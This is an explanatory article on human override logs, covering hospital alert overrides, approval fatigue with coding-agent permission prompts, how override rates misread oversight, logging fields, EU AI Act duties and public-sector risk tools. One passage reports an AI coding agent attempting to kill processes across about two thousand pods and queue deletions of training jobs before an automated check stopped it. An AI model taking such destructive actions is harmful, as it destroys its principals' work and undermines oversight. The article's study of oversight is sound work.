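# Human override logs: measuring AI reliability and overseer attention, and the risks of training on them

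## What an override log is and what people want from it

An override log is a record of what people did when a computer system gave them advice, warned them or proposed an action. Researchers have studied such records in hospitals for about two decades, because the software doctors use to write prescriptions also checks them for danger. Makers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, now collect the same kind of data.

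A typical hospital entry starts with a doctor ordering a drug. The software finds that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or go ahead. In this case the doctor goes ahead and picks a reason from a menu, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated this combination". *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists both among the common reasons collected from 23 studies of such warnings. The software stores the warning, the response and the reason.

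Many real entries hold less than that. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million warnings from two Riyadh hospitals that used a system of this kind. Doctors had overridden 95% of them. The stored reason for 43% of the overrides was "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the physician overrode the warning, and for another 38% it was "No Overridden Reason Selected". Doctors typed their own text about 13,000 times, and 68% of those entries were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Entries like these don't show whether the doctor read the warning.

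### The basic terms

*Decision support* is software that advises a person about a particular case, and an *alert* is an on-screen warning or reminder from that software. An *override* is a person's decision not to follow a system's recommendation, warning or proposed action. An *acceptance* is a decision to follow it, whether or not the person examined it. A complete override log records every output the system showed and the response to each, including acceptances. Without the acceptances, one cannot calculate the *override rate*, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs shown.

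The *overseer* is the person who can accept or override an AI's output, such as a clinician, a developer working with a coding agent, a judge with a computed risk score, or a safety driver in an automated car. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They add that intervening requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. A doctor who can override a warning but has no time to read it has the control without the understanding.

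Overseers can develop *alert fatigue*, a declining response to alerts caused by their number, repetition or low relevance. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, criticised the concept as poorly defined and distinguished two mechanisms: cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more than they can sort into relevant and irrelevant, and desensitisation, in which they stop noticing a particular alert because they have seen it so often. An overloaded clinician needs fewer useless alerts, while a desensitised one needs the old alerts retired or redesigned. In records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, which fits overload. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over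 the following months, which is evidence against desensitisation, though from a small number of reminders.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough independently. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it leads to two kinds of error when the system is imperfect: people follow bad advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems the system failed to point out (errors of omission). An override log can only contain errors of commission, because when the system shows nothing, there is nothing to accept or override. The term also appears in European Union law. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to "disregard, override or reverse"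 the system's output.

### The habitual click

Alert fatigue shows up in a log as unthinking overrides, and automation bias as unthinking acceptances. A hospital alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, and overriding it is the quickest way to get back to work. An AI agent that asks permission stops working until it gets an answer, and saying yes is the quickest way to get it moving again.

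Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approved 97% of the requests, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and in August 2026 it began to replace them with an automated check for most individual and team plans. By contrast, the median clinician in the records that Ancker and colleagues studied received nearly a thousand warnings about drug interactions and allergies a year and accepted 0.0% of them.

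An override rate of 3% and one of almost 100% can therefore both mean that nobody is reading, but neither proves it. A careful developer will approve nearly every command if nearly all of them are safe, and a careful doctor will dismiss nearly every warning if nearly all of them are irrelevant. Anthropic concedes that most of the commands were probably routine, but points out that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to refuse it. This is some evidence that users pay too little attention to commands, but even attentive users might reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

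### Four outcomes and three rates

Whether a click did any harm depends on something the log usually lacks, namely whether the system's output was right. Each output is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or overrides it, which makes four combinations. Three quantities describe how often each occurs:

- *e*, the AI error rate, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. For alerts it is the share that were unneeded.
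- *s*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides.
- *f*, the false-override rate, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides.

| Output and response | Share of all outputs | With a hospital alert | With an AI agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, overridden | *e* × *s* | The doctor dismisses an unneeded warning | The developer blocks a harmful command |
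| Wrong, accepted | *e* × (1 − *s*) | The doctor changes a sound prescription for no good reason | The developer lets a harmful command run |
| Right, overridden | (1 − *e*) × *f* | The doctor dismisses a warning the patient needed | The developer blocks a command that would have helped |
| Right, accepted | (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*) | The doctor heeds a needed warning | The developer lets a sound command run |

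For the purposes of *e*, an alert can be wrong even when the software has applied its rule correctly. Two reviewers working with Alsaidan and colleagues examined 307 overridden alerts. They judged that 246 had followed their own rules, and that the doctor was right to override 244, given the patient. At least 183 alerts must therefore have followed their rule and still deserved dismissal. For instance, a warning about duplicate drugs can appear when a doctor combines tablets of different strengths to make up a single dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. That warning follows its rule, but it counts as wrong because it is of no use to the doctor or the patient.

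In an imaginary hospital, an AI recommends a dose for each patient, and the doctor either accepts it or enters a different one. After 1,000 recommendations, the log holds 100 overrides and 900 acceptances, an override rate of 10%. Suppose 80 of the recommendations were wrong and doctors overrode 60 of those. Then the AI's error rate, *e*, is 8%, and the share of wrong recommendations that doctors overrode, *s*, is 75%. The other 20 patients got a wrong dose with a doctor's approval. Doctors also overrode 40 of the 920 sound recommendations, so the share of sound recommendations overridden, *f*, is a little over 4%. But the hospital can't work out these rates from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many of the 100 overrides replaced sound recommendations or how many of the 900 accepted recommendations were wrong.

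Someone who clicks out of habit, without reading, treats right and wrong outputs alike, so *s* and *f* come out about equal. Both are close to 100% for a doctor who dismisses every alert and close to zero for a developer who approves every command. A high catch rate alone is therefore no sign of attention, since the doctor who dismisses everything "catches" every unneeded alert. The gap between *s* and *f* distinguishes that doctor from an attentive one.

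The most harmful kind of mistake differs by setting. With alerts, it is overriding one that the patient needed. Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors had been right to override only 16 of the 37 alerts in their sample about newly recorded drug allergies. Overriding the rest could have caused reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock. Heeding an unneeded alert usually does less harm, although the patient may lose a useful drug.

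When an agent proposes actions, the main danger is that the overseer accepts a wrong one. In one long-running session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check stopped it, but a developer approving by reflex would have let it through. Blocking a sound command mostly just causes delay. With the dosing adviser, both accepting and overriding can do harm, since a doctor can accept a bad dose or replace a good one with a worse one.

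### Measurement and training

People want an override log for two purposes. The first is to measure the AI and the people overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an error in one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. A log is one way for developers to learn what happens during real-time oversight.

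Override logs can help find faulty alerts. For *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read the comments that clinicians at a large Boston hospital group had typed while overriding alerts, suspecting that the angry ones might be justified. One alert warned of low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin. A clinician had written, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". That potassium (K) level was well above the alert's threshold of 3.0. The alert fired whenever the laboratory had stored a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample) where the software expected a number. After a repair, these alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Such comments led the researchers to 75 alert rules that were broken or could be improved, more than a quarter of the system's active rules.

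Anthropic used its data to measure the people overseeing the AI, taking the 97% approval rate as evidence about users' attention. Measuring the overseers and measuring the AI depend on each other. The hospital can treat the dosing adviser's 100 overrides as evidence of bad recommendations only if it assumes that its doctors override for good reasons, and it can't use them to judge the doctors without already knowing how many of the recommendations were bad.

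The other purpose of the log is to train the model to recommend what overseers chose. Chatbot developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An override has much the same form, with the system's recommendation as the rejected option and the overseer's choice as the preferred one. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides. Misreading the log does more damage in training than in a report to management, because it will affect what the model recommends for the next patient.

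### System failure or expert signal

A disagreement about what an override is underlies both purposes. Much of the hospital literature treats an override as a failure of the system, a gap between the software's advice and the clinician's decision that should be closed. Published override rates of 46% to 96% make this view understandable. Those who hold it do not necessarily blame the clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) attributes the high rates to alerts that are not specific enough, meaning that they appear for many patients who are in no danger. On this view, the dosing adviser's log shows 100 occasions when its advice was wasted, and a better adviser would reduce that number.

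Singh and colleagues call the failure reading "exactly wrong". A clinician who weighs a recommendation against what they know of the patient, and then does something else, supplies an expert judgement that would be expensive to obtain any other way. On this reading, the 100 overrides are 100 corrections, and perhaps the most valuable entries in the log. The digoxin alert and all the angry comments from Boston fit this description. Singh and colleagues attribute other overrides to lack of time, or to clinicians doubting their own skill to carry out a treatment they agree with.

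The menu of reasons helps only partly here. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) studied intensive care at a hospital where clinicians could give one of six reasons for an override. One was "Inaccurate warning", which plainly states that the clinician disagrees with the alert, and clinicians chose it in only 1% of overrides. Two reviewers checked 93 of these cases against the patients' charts. They found that the clinicians had been right in 61, including 40 of the 48 that concerned allergies, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In all 15 cases that concerned drug interactions, however, they found that the warning was accurate and the override inappropriate. The clinicians may have thought the risk was under control because intensive-care staff watch their patients closely.

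## What to record so that overrides can be interpreted later

The intensive-care clinicians who called accurate drug-interaction warnings inaccurate may have meant only that they were already managing the risk. To find out, a reviewer has to rely on what the log recorded. The table shows a complete log entry from the imaginary hospital's dosing adviser, in which a doctor lowers the recommended dose of warfarin.

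| Field | Example entry | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Warfarin, 5 mg a day | What share of all recommendations did doctors override? |
| System version | 4.2 | Does the current system still make this mistake? |
| What the overseer saw | Recommended dose and last clotting test, but not the list of new drugs | Did the doctor have enough information to judge? |
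| Response (accept, modify or reject) | Modify | Did the doctor object to the drug or only to the dose? |
| Action finally taken | 3 mg a day | What did the doctor prefer? |
| Time to respond | 14 seconds | Was there time to read the recommendation? |
| Earlier prompts that session | 22 | Was the doctor overloaded? |
| Reason | "Started antibiotic" | Why does the doctor say they disagreed? |
| Later outcome | Clotting test in range after a week | How did the patient do? |
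| Still reversible? | Yes, the pharmacy had not dispensed the drug | Could the override still change anything? |

Storing every output provides the denominator for the override rate, but an analyst also needs to know which outputs belong to the same decision. Alsaidan and colleagues counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients in Riyadh, against 38 for outpatients. A doctor there who combined tablets to make up one dose of warfarin could set off several duplicate-drug warnings. If each entry carries an order number, the analyst can count decisions as well as alerts. The type of alert is also needed to interpret the override rate. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of the Riyadh alerts, so the overall override rate of 95% mostly reflects how doctors treated those warnings. Doctors overrode only 49% of the alerts about newly recorded drug allergies.

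Recording the system version keeps old faults from counting against a repaired system. Boston's digoxin alert had the same name before and after its repair, but the angry comments from before the repair describe a fault that no longer exists. For an AI agent, the version should cover the underlying model and the agent's instructions, since a change to either can change what the agent proposes.

The record of what the overseer saw is easy to lose. If a laboratory result reaches the chart at three o'clock, an override made at two o'clock can look careless to anyone who reads the chart the next day. In the forum thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a European Commission website, Thokozile Phiri (2026) asked whether organisations could show six months later what a clinician had seen, including any confidence score. Phiri wrote that many can show that an override took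 place, but far fewer can show the circumstances. Another commenter, Royce Priem, replied that paperwork written later cannot reconstruct what was on the screen or whether the person could still intervene. These are the opinions of individuals on a forum, but the laboratory example suggests they are right that it is hard to establish later what was on the screen.

Recording whether the action was still reversible matters most with agents. If a deletion has already run, a developer can't prevent it by rejecting it, and approving it isn't oversight either. Tom Crick (2026) makes the general point in *Human rights in the loop* that an override gives little assurance if people cannot use it in the time available.

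Response time and the number of earlier prompts can help show whether the overseer was paying attention, although neither is conclusive. Ancker and colleagues could link acceptance to workload only because their data included the number of reminders per visit. The date for measuring the later outcome needs to be set in advance, so that nobody can pick one that suits them. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital stay within 90 days. The outcome alone doesn't show who was right, because a patient can do well after a bad decision.

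The log should also include the overseer's role, because some alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompted hospital staff to check which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. The alert also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record. If that provider dismissed it, the hospital could not tell from the dismissal whether the medicines needed checking.

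### What counts as an override

Two hospitals with identical doctors and software can report very different override rates because they count different actions as overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. The published override rate is 59.6%, from 742 overrides. Physicians clicked "remind me next visit" another 182 times, which the study classed as deferrals. Counting these as overrides raises the rate to 74%.

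The rate can also fall a long way if some overrides count as partial agreement. In 650 of the 742 overrides, the physician's chosen reason was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In another 11, the physician planned to order a different dose. Counting all of these as partial agreement leaves 81 overrides, or 6.5%. Neither extreme is obviously wrong. Repeating a doubtful measurement before prescribing is good medicine, but the log doesn't show how many physicians did so. In 18 cases, the physician had clicked "remind me next visit" more than once, and repeated deferral is hard to tell from refusal.

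Modified orders cause a different problem because their meaning depends on the system. A doctor who responds to a warning by lowering the dose instead of cancelling the drug has heeded the warning, but a doctor who lowers a dose that an AI recommended has overridden the AI. An analyst who pools data from the two systems and puts every "modify" in the same category will misclassify one group. Singh and colleagues argue that a modification is more valuable than a plain rejection because it shows what the clinician preferred as well as what they turned down.

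Whether a response counts as an override can depend on how long the log follows the order. Suppose a doctor dismisses a warning about a patient's kidneys during a consultation, then lowers the dose an hour later. A hospital that logs only the click would count this as an override, but if it followed the order for a day, it would count it as a delayed acceptance. The hospital has to choose how long to follow each order, and a longer period includes more changes unrelated to the warning.

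Logs should record "not opened" as a separate response for passive alerts, which appear as an icon or a line in the margin and don't interrupt the doctor. Counting unopened alerts as overrides treats unread warnings as rejected ones. Leaving them out could produce a high acceptance rate for a system that almost everyone ignores, because the rate would include only the few people who look.

It is safer to store these raw events separately and apply a definition afterwards. An analyst can merge deferrals with overrides, but can't separate them if the software stored both as "not accepted".

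### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The reason field is often the least reliable field in the log, even though it looks like the most useful. Poly and colleagues collected common reasons for overriding allergy warnings, including "will monitor" and "other", the latter sometimes with no explanatory text. The reasons for overriding drug interaction warnings include "will adjust the dose as recommended". A doctor who chooses this reason agrees with the warning and intends to follow it, yet the log counts an override. "Will monitor" also states an intention, and only later entries, such as an order for a blood test, can show whether anyone followed through.

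A menu of override reasons can lack any informative choice. In Riyadh, the software required doctors to choose a reason, but "No Overridden Reason Selected" was apparently one of the choices. Most of the other options record who approved the override or that somebody had reviewed the matter, such as "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Pharmacist Reviewed Allergy". None states a fact about the patient or a fault in the alert, so doctors had to type such reasons themselves. One doctor typed an explanation that a reviewer of a duplicate-drug warning would need: the patient's refills fell due at different times, so the patient had received all the prescriptions that day.

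Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some override reasons deferred to another party, although other users often can't see these reasons. A doctor might leave a check to the pharmacist in a note that the pharmacist never receives. In many other overrides, users said the alert was inaccurate, which Wright and colleagues took as a sign that alerts should be more specific. But that claim can be wrong, as in the intensive-care interaction cases, so reviewers need to check stated reasons against the patient's chart.

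Free-text comments are messier than menu choices but can reveal faults that no menu option covers. *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, a Healthcare IT News article, reports that the Boston team had earlier gathered 68 cases of malfunctioning clinical decision support (CDS) alerts from American healthcare institutions. Users had most often reported the faults through ordinary channels such as the help desk, but five came to light only because a student researcher reading override comments happened to notice something odd.

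Aaron and colleagues then systematically reviewed every alert rule with at least ten comments. They read a sample of each rule's comments and classified the rule as broken, improvable or not broken. To show staff where to look, they also tried three ways of ranking the rules automatically: by number of comments, by a list of "cranky" words, and by a simple statistical classifier trained on sample comments. They considered the word list practical even for organisations with few resources, but recommended reading all comments regularly where possible. Their method could not detect broken rules whose alerts people dismissed without commenting, so the number of faults they found is a minimum.

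### Five kinds of disagreement

Even when the reason given for an override is honest and specific, the organisation still has to decide how to respond. Singh and colleagues propose five types of override, each of which needs a different response. Several of their examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that guidelines recommend for heart failure.

| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
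| Context | The patient has said that they don't take their medicine, and the chart doesn't mention it | The information the system receives |
| Judgment | An experienced internist sees the same data as the system but rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today, so the clinician will do it next week | Nothing in the model; leave the override out of its training data |
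| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off on the treatment | The system's knowledge of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers the patient to avoid the risk | The support the nurse gets |

The comments on the blood pressure alert suggest that the scheme captures some of physicians' actual reasons for overriding it. Physicians wrote that patients couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, that they disagreed with the advice, and that the alert disrupted their work. They also passed responsibility to other physicians, which is harder to classify because it could follow from a clinic's rules, a lack of confidence, or a sensible view that the patient's kidney specialist should decide.

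Nobody labels overrides by type, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the type from patterns across many entries. A single entry that reads "SGLT2 inhibitor rejected, referred to cardiology" fits judgment, protocol and capability equally well. If one nurse refers every such patient while colleagues in the same clinic start the drug themselves, capability is the more likely explanation. If everyone in the clinic refers these patients, they may be following a protocol. If a clinician refers only patients with abnormal blood results, it looks more like judgment. A treatment that starts a week later points to workflow. These inferences require the log to record the clinician's identity, the final action and the follow-up.

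The labels can still be wrong. A nurse who lacks confidence may work in a clinic that also requires a cardiologist's approval, and the log can't show which of the two explains the nurse's decision. Singh and colleagues developed the scheme while working on a live clinical system and say they will report its validation separately. For now, the five types are more useful as a list of explanations to rule out than as labels that software can assign reliably.

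### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as the administration of justice. The Act divides the duties between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Four of its articles, as published on the European Commission's website, are relevant to override logs.

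*Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. An override seems to qualify, but the article doesn't mention overrides, reasons or response times. It gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

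*Article 14* gives overseers the power to override the system and requires that they be able to stop it safely, but it does not require a record of either action.

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also requires them to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to see whether a patient was admitted to hospital within 90 days, but too short to compare this year's overrides with last year's.

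*Article 72* requires providers to systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including data that "may be provided by deployers". The article itself does not require a deployer, such as a hospital, to send its override log to the provider.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 72 took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet because the rules that define high-risk systems were also postponed. The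 Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Technical standards may fill in some of the missing fields. The draft European standard on AI logging includes events that deployers need for monitoring, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. It was not yet final in June, when Adam Leon Smith (2026) described it in *Two standards, one architecture*. By October, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). An organisation that starts logging now therefore has to choose most of the fields itself, and one that waits for the law may end up with a compliant log that lacks the information needed to interpret any override.

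### The log as a record of employees

An override log detailed enough to explain decisions also records how people do their jobs, including who disagreed with the system, how fast they answered and how often things went badly afterwards. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It doesn't specifically require employers to say who will read the override reasons, or whether managers may use those reasons in appraisals.

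This probably makes people less candid, though there is little direct evidence of how much. A nurse practitioner who avoids a drug because they have never prescribed it may write "clinical judgement" instead, since a supervisor can read the log and that reason is safer and hard to disprove. A doctor who was short of time may write "will monitor" rather than admit they didn't read the warning. Capability and workflow overrides would then be the most likely to have misleading reasons, and a model could be trained on them as if they were expert disagreement.

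To separate capability from judgment, Singh and colleagues propose estimating a score between 0 and 1 for each clinician in each clinical area, and they mention using it in analysis for supervisors. The score is meant to show who needs support, but staff could reasonably see it as a performance rating. Removing names from the log would protect staff, but would also remove the patterns that distinguish an inexperienced nurse from a sceptical expert. One compromise is to replace names with stable codes and withhold the key from line managers. Analysts could still follow one person's decisions over time, although colleagues in a small clinic might easily guess whose they were.

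## What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate is easy to calculate from a complete log, and most studies of hospital alerts report it. It adds together overrides of wrong outputs and overrides of right ones:

override rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. In the imaginary hospital these were 8%, 75% and 4.3%, which gives the 10% in the log. Many other combinations would give the same 10%, and the table shows three of them, each for 1,000 recommendations.

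| | Fair adviser, attentive doctors | Poor adviser, careless doctors | Good adviser, distrustful doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Catch rate (*s*) | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| False-override rate (*f*) | 1.1% | 5.7% | 9.8% |
| Wrong, overridden | 90 | 60 | 4 |
| Right, overridden | 10 | 40 | 96 |
| **All overrides** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Wrong, accepted | 10 | 240 | 16 |

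Each case calls for a different response. If the doctors are attentive, they let 10 wrong doses through, and the hospital might reasonably ask for a better adviser. If the adviser is poor and the doctors are careless, 240 patients get a wrong dose, and the hospital should probably switch the adviser off. If the adviser is good but the doctors distrust it, most of the harm may come from their replacing 96 sound doses.

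The hospital needs to measure two of the three quantities before it can calculate the third. Suppose an outside review establishes that 8% of the recommendations were wrong. The doctors could have reached 100 overrides by catching none of the errors and rejecting 10.9% of the sound recommendations, or by catching every error and rejecting 2.2% of the sound ones.

When the error rate is known, the override rate gives the maximum share of errors that doctors could have caught, because they can't have caught more errors than they made overrides. If 30% of recommendations are wrong and doctors override 10% of all recommendations, they caught at most a third of the errors. This maximum is most useful when the override rate is far below the error rate.

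### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Suppose the hospital's overrides fall from 100 to 50 per 1,000 recommendations over a year. The company that sells the adviser will probably call this an improvement.

It may be right. If doctors are as attentive as before, so that *s* and *f* haven't changed, the adviser's error rate must have dropped from 8% to about 0.9%. It has to drop that far because doctors rejected sound recommendations in 40 of the original 100 overrides, and a better adviser doesn't reduce that number. Only about two patients in every thousand would now get a wrong dose with a doctor's approval.

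But the override rate could fall by the same amount if the adviser were no better and doctors had stopped reading half of its recommendations. They would catch 30 errors instead of 60 and reject 20 sound recommendations instead of 40, which also makes 50 overrides. Then 50 patients per thousand would get a wrong dose, up from 20.

A steady rate can mislead too. When the AI's error rate changes and overseers behave as before, the effect on the override rate is:

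change in override rate = change in *e* × (*s* − *f*)

If the adviser's error rate rose from 8% to 18%, the original doctors' override rate would rise by about 7 percentage points, and somebody would probably notice. For the careless doctors in the table, who override 20% of wrong recommendations and 5.7% of sound ones, the same increase would add only 1.4 points. For a doctor who accepts everything by habit, *s* and *f* are equal, so the rate wouldn't change. The override rate is therefore a poor warning of rising error where people have stopped checking, which is where a warning is most needed.

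### Published rates for hospital alerts

Override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Separating the alerts by type doesn't narrow the range much.

| Type of alert | Range of override rates |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% |

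The extreme figures for alerts about older patients come from two studies of intensive care. Doctors overrode 87.1% of these alerts in the earlier study, which used data from 2009 to 2011, and about 2% in the later one, which used data from 2016 and 2017. The drop seems more likely to reflect differences in the alerts, or in how the researchers counted, than such a large rise in doctors' attentiveness, particularly as the override rates for allergy, interaction and kidney alerts were all higher in the later study.

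Override rates also vary by setting. One study in the review found that doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors may have less time to read alerts. They may also give more drugs as single doses, which would make some interactions less of a concern.

In the Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, override rates ranged from 97.8% for dose-range alerts to 1.9% for a rare "stop order" alert, which doctors overrode 21 times out of 1,116. If the hospitals had switched off the duplicate-drug warnings that dominated their log, doctors would have seen about 3.5 million fewer alerts, but the overall override rate would have risen from 95.2% to 96.9%. A manager judging the change by that rate would conclude it had made things worse.

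The override rate is a poor measure of the burden on doctors. At the same hospitals, doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts for inpatients (93.6%) than for outpatients (97.8%), but they had to override about eight times as many alerts per drug ordered for inpatients.

More recent figures are no lower. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite a newer systematic review that found override rates of 44% to 97% for allergy alerts. At their own hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

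The override rate in Birmingham barely changed with the apparent danger. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% when it wasn't. They overrode 98.7% when the drug exactly matched the one on the patient's allergy list and 99% when it only belonged to the same class. These differences are statistically significant because there were so many alerts, but they are too small to matter in practice.

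This looks like habitual clicking, since people who read the alerts would presumably heed the dangerous ones more often. However, 70% of the alerts were for a drug the patient had received before, in most cases after the allergy was recorded, so nearly all the alerts may have been unnecessary, including those that looked dangerous. Masud and colleagues offer both explanations. Physicians told them informally that they expect the false alarms and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. This is evidence of habit, but a doctor who overrides alerts by habit can still be right nearly every time.

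### Near-zero rates in public administration

Public agencies have reported rates at the other extreme. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups. Each answer to its 24 questions scored between 0 and 8 points, and anyone with more than 59 points went into the group considered hardest to employ, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. About a third of unemployed people ended up in that group, which had little access to training or subsidised work.

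The job centres' counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures quoted in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Of the counsellors, 49.3% had changed a result at least once, so evidently many knew they could.

The rate was low partly because overriding took more effort than accepting. A counsellor who changed a result had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded all such changes. With hospital alerts, overriding is usually easier than accepting, so some of the difference between 0.58% and 98.9% is probably due to how much effort an override takes.

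Evidence suggests that many counsellors just followed the computer. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most about 15 seconds per question. Jędrzej Niklas wrote in *Profiling the unemployed* (HIIG, 2018) that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker. Others used the result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

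But counsellors also exercised judgement that an override log would not record. They answered most of the questions themselves, and the unemployed person couldn't see the options. When people gave a reason for being out of work that wasn't on the list, such as homelessness, the counsellor had to choose another. One ticked "too much competition" if the only obstacle was the lack of an address. A counsellor who chose answers to put someone in a particular group would not need to override the result, and the software would record an acceptance.

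If 5% of the results were wrong, overrides can have corrected at most 12% of them. That would be damning if the counsellors only checked the final result, but some of them may have prevented wrong results earlier, or introduced errors, through the answers they entered. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the policies, organisations, professional roles and technology that affect how people supervise a system.

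RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, raises similar problems with less data. Staff interview each prisoner and rate up to 43 risk factors, and the software calculates a low, medium or high risk of outcomes such as reoffending. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the level fits. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This suggests an override rate of 5% or less, but it is his estimate, not a published count. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads the auditing company Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that there was "no measurement" of how people handle the algorithm's suggestions.

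Government sources told the Catalan newspaper Ara that RisCanvi is successful in 75% to 80% of cases. Combined with the 95% figure, this estimate suggests, but does not establish, that validators miss most of the tool's mistakes. If 20% of its ratings are wrong and validators change at most 5% of all ratings, they correct at most a quarter of the errors. If 25% are wrong, they correct at most a fifth.

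That conclusion depends on what counts as a mistake. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm for the Catalan government, found that the full version rated 81% of the people who went on to reoffend as medium or low risk. The audit counted only a high rating as a correct prediction for these people. Official figures from 2014, reported by AlgorithmWatch, put the sensitivity (the share of reoffenders correctly identified) at 77%, but they counted a medium rating as correct too. The two figures also come from different years and versions, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

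Validators can't know who will reoffend, either. If a prisoner with a one-in-five chance of reoffending gets a low rating and then reoffends, the rating may still have been reasonable. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) explains that the tool's training data record whether someone returns to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Working this out involves complicated legal rules, and officials don't do it regularly, so validators are unlikely to get prompt, systematic feedback on their decisions.

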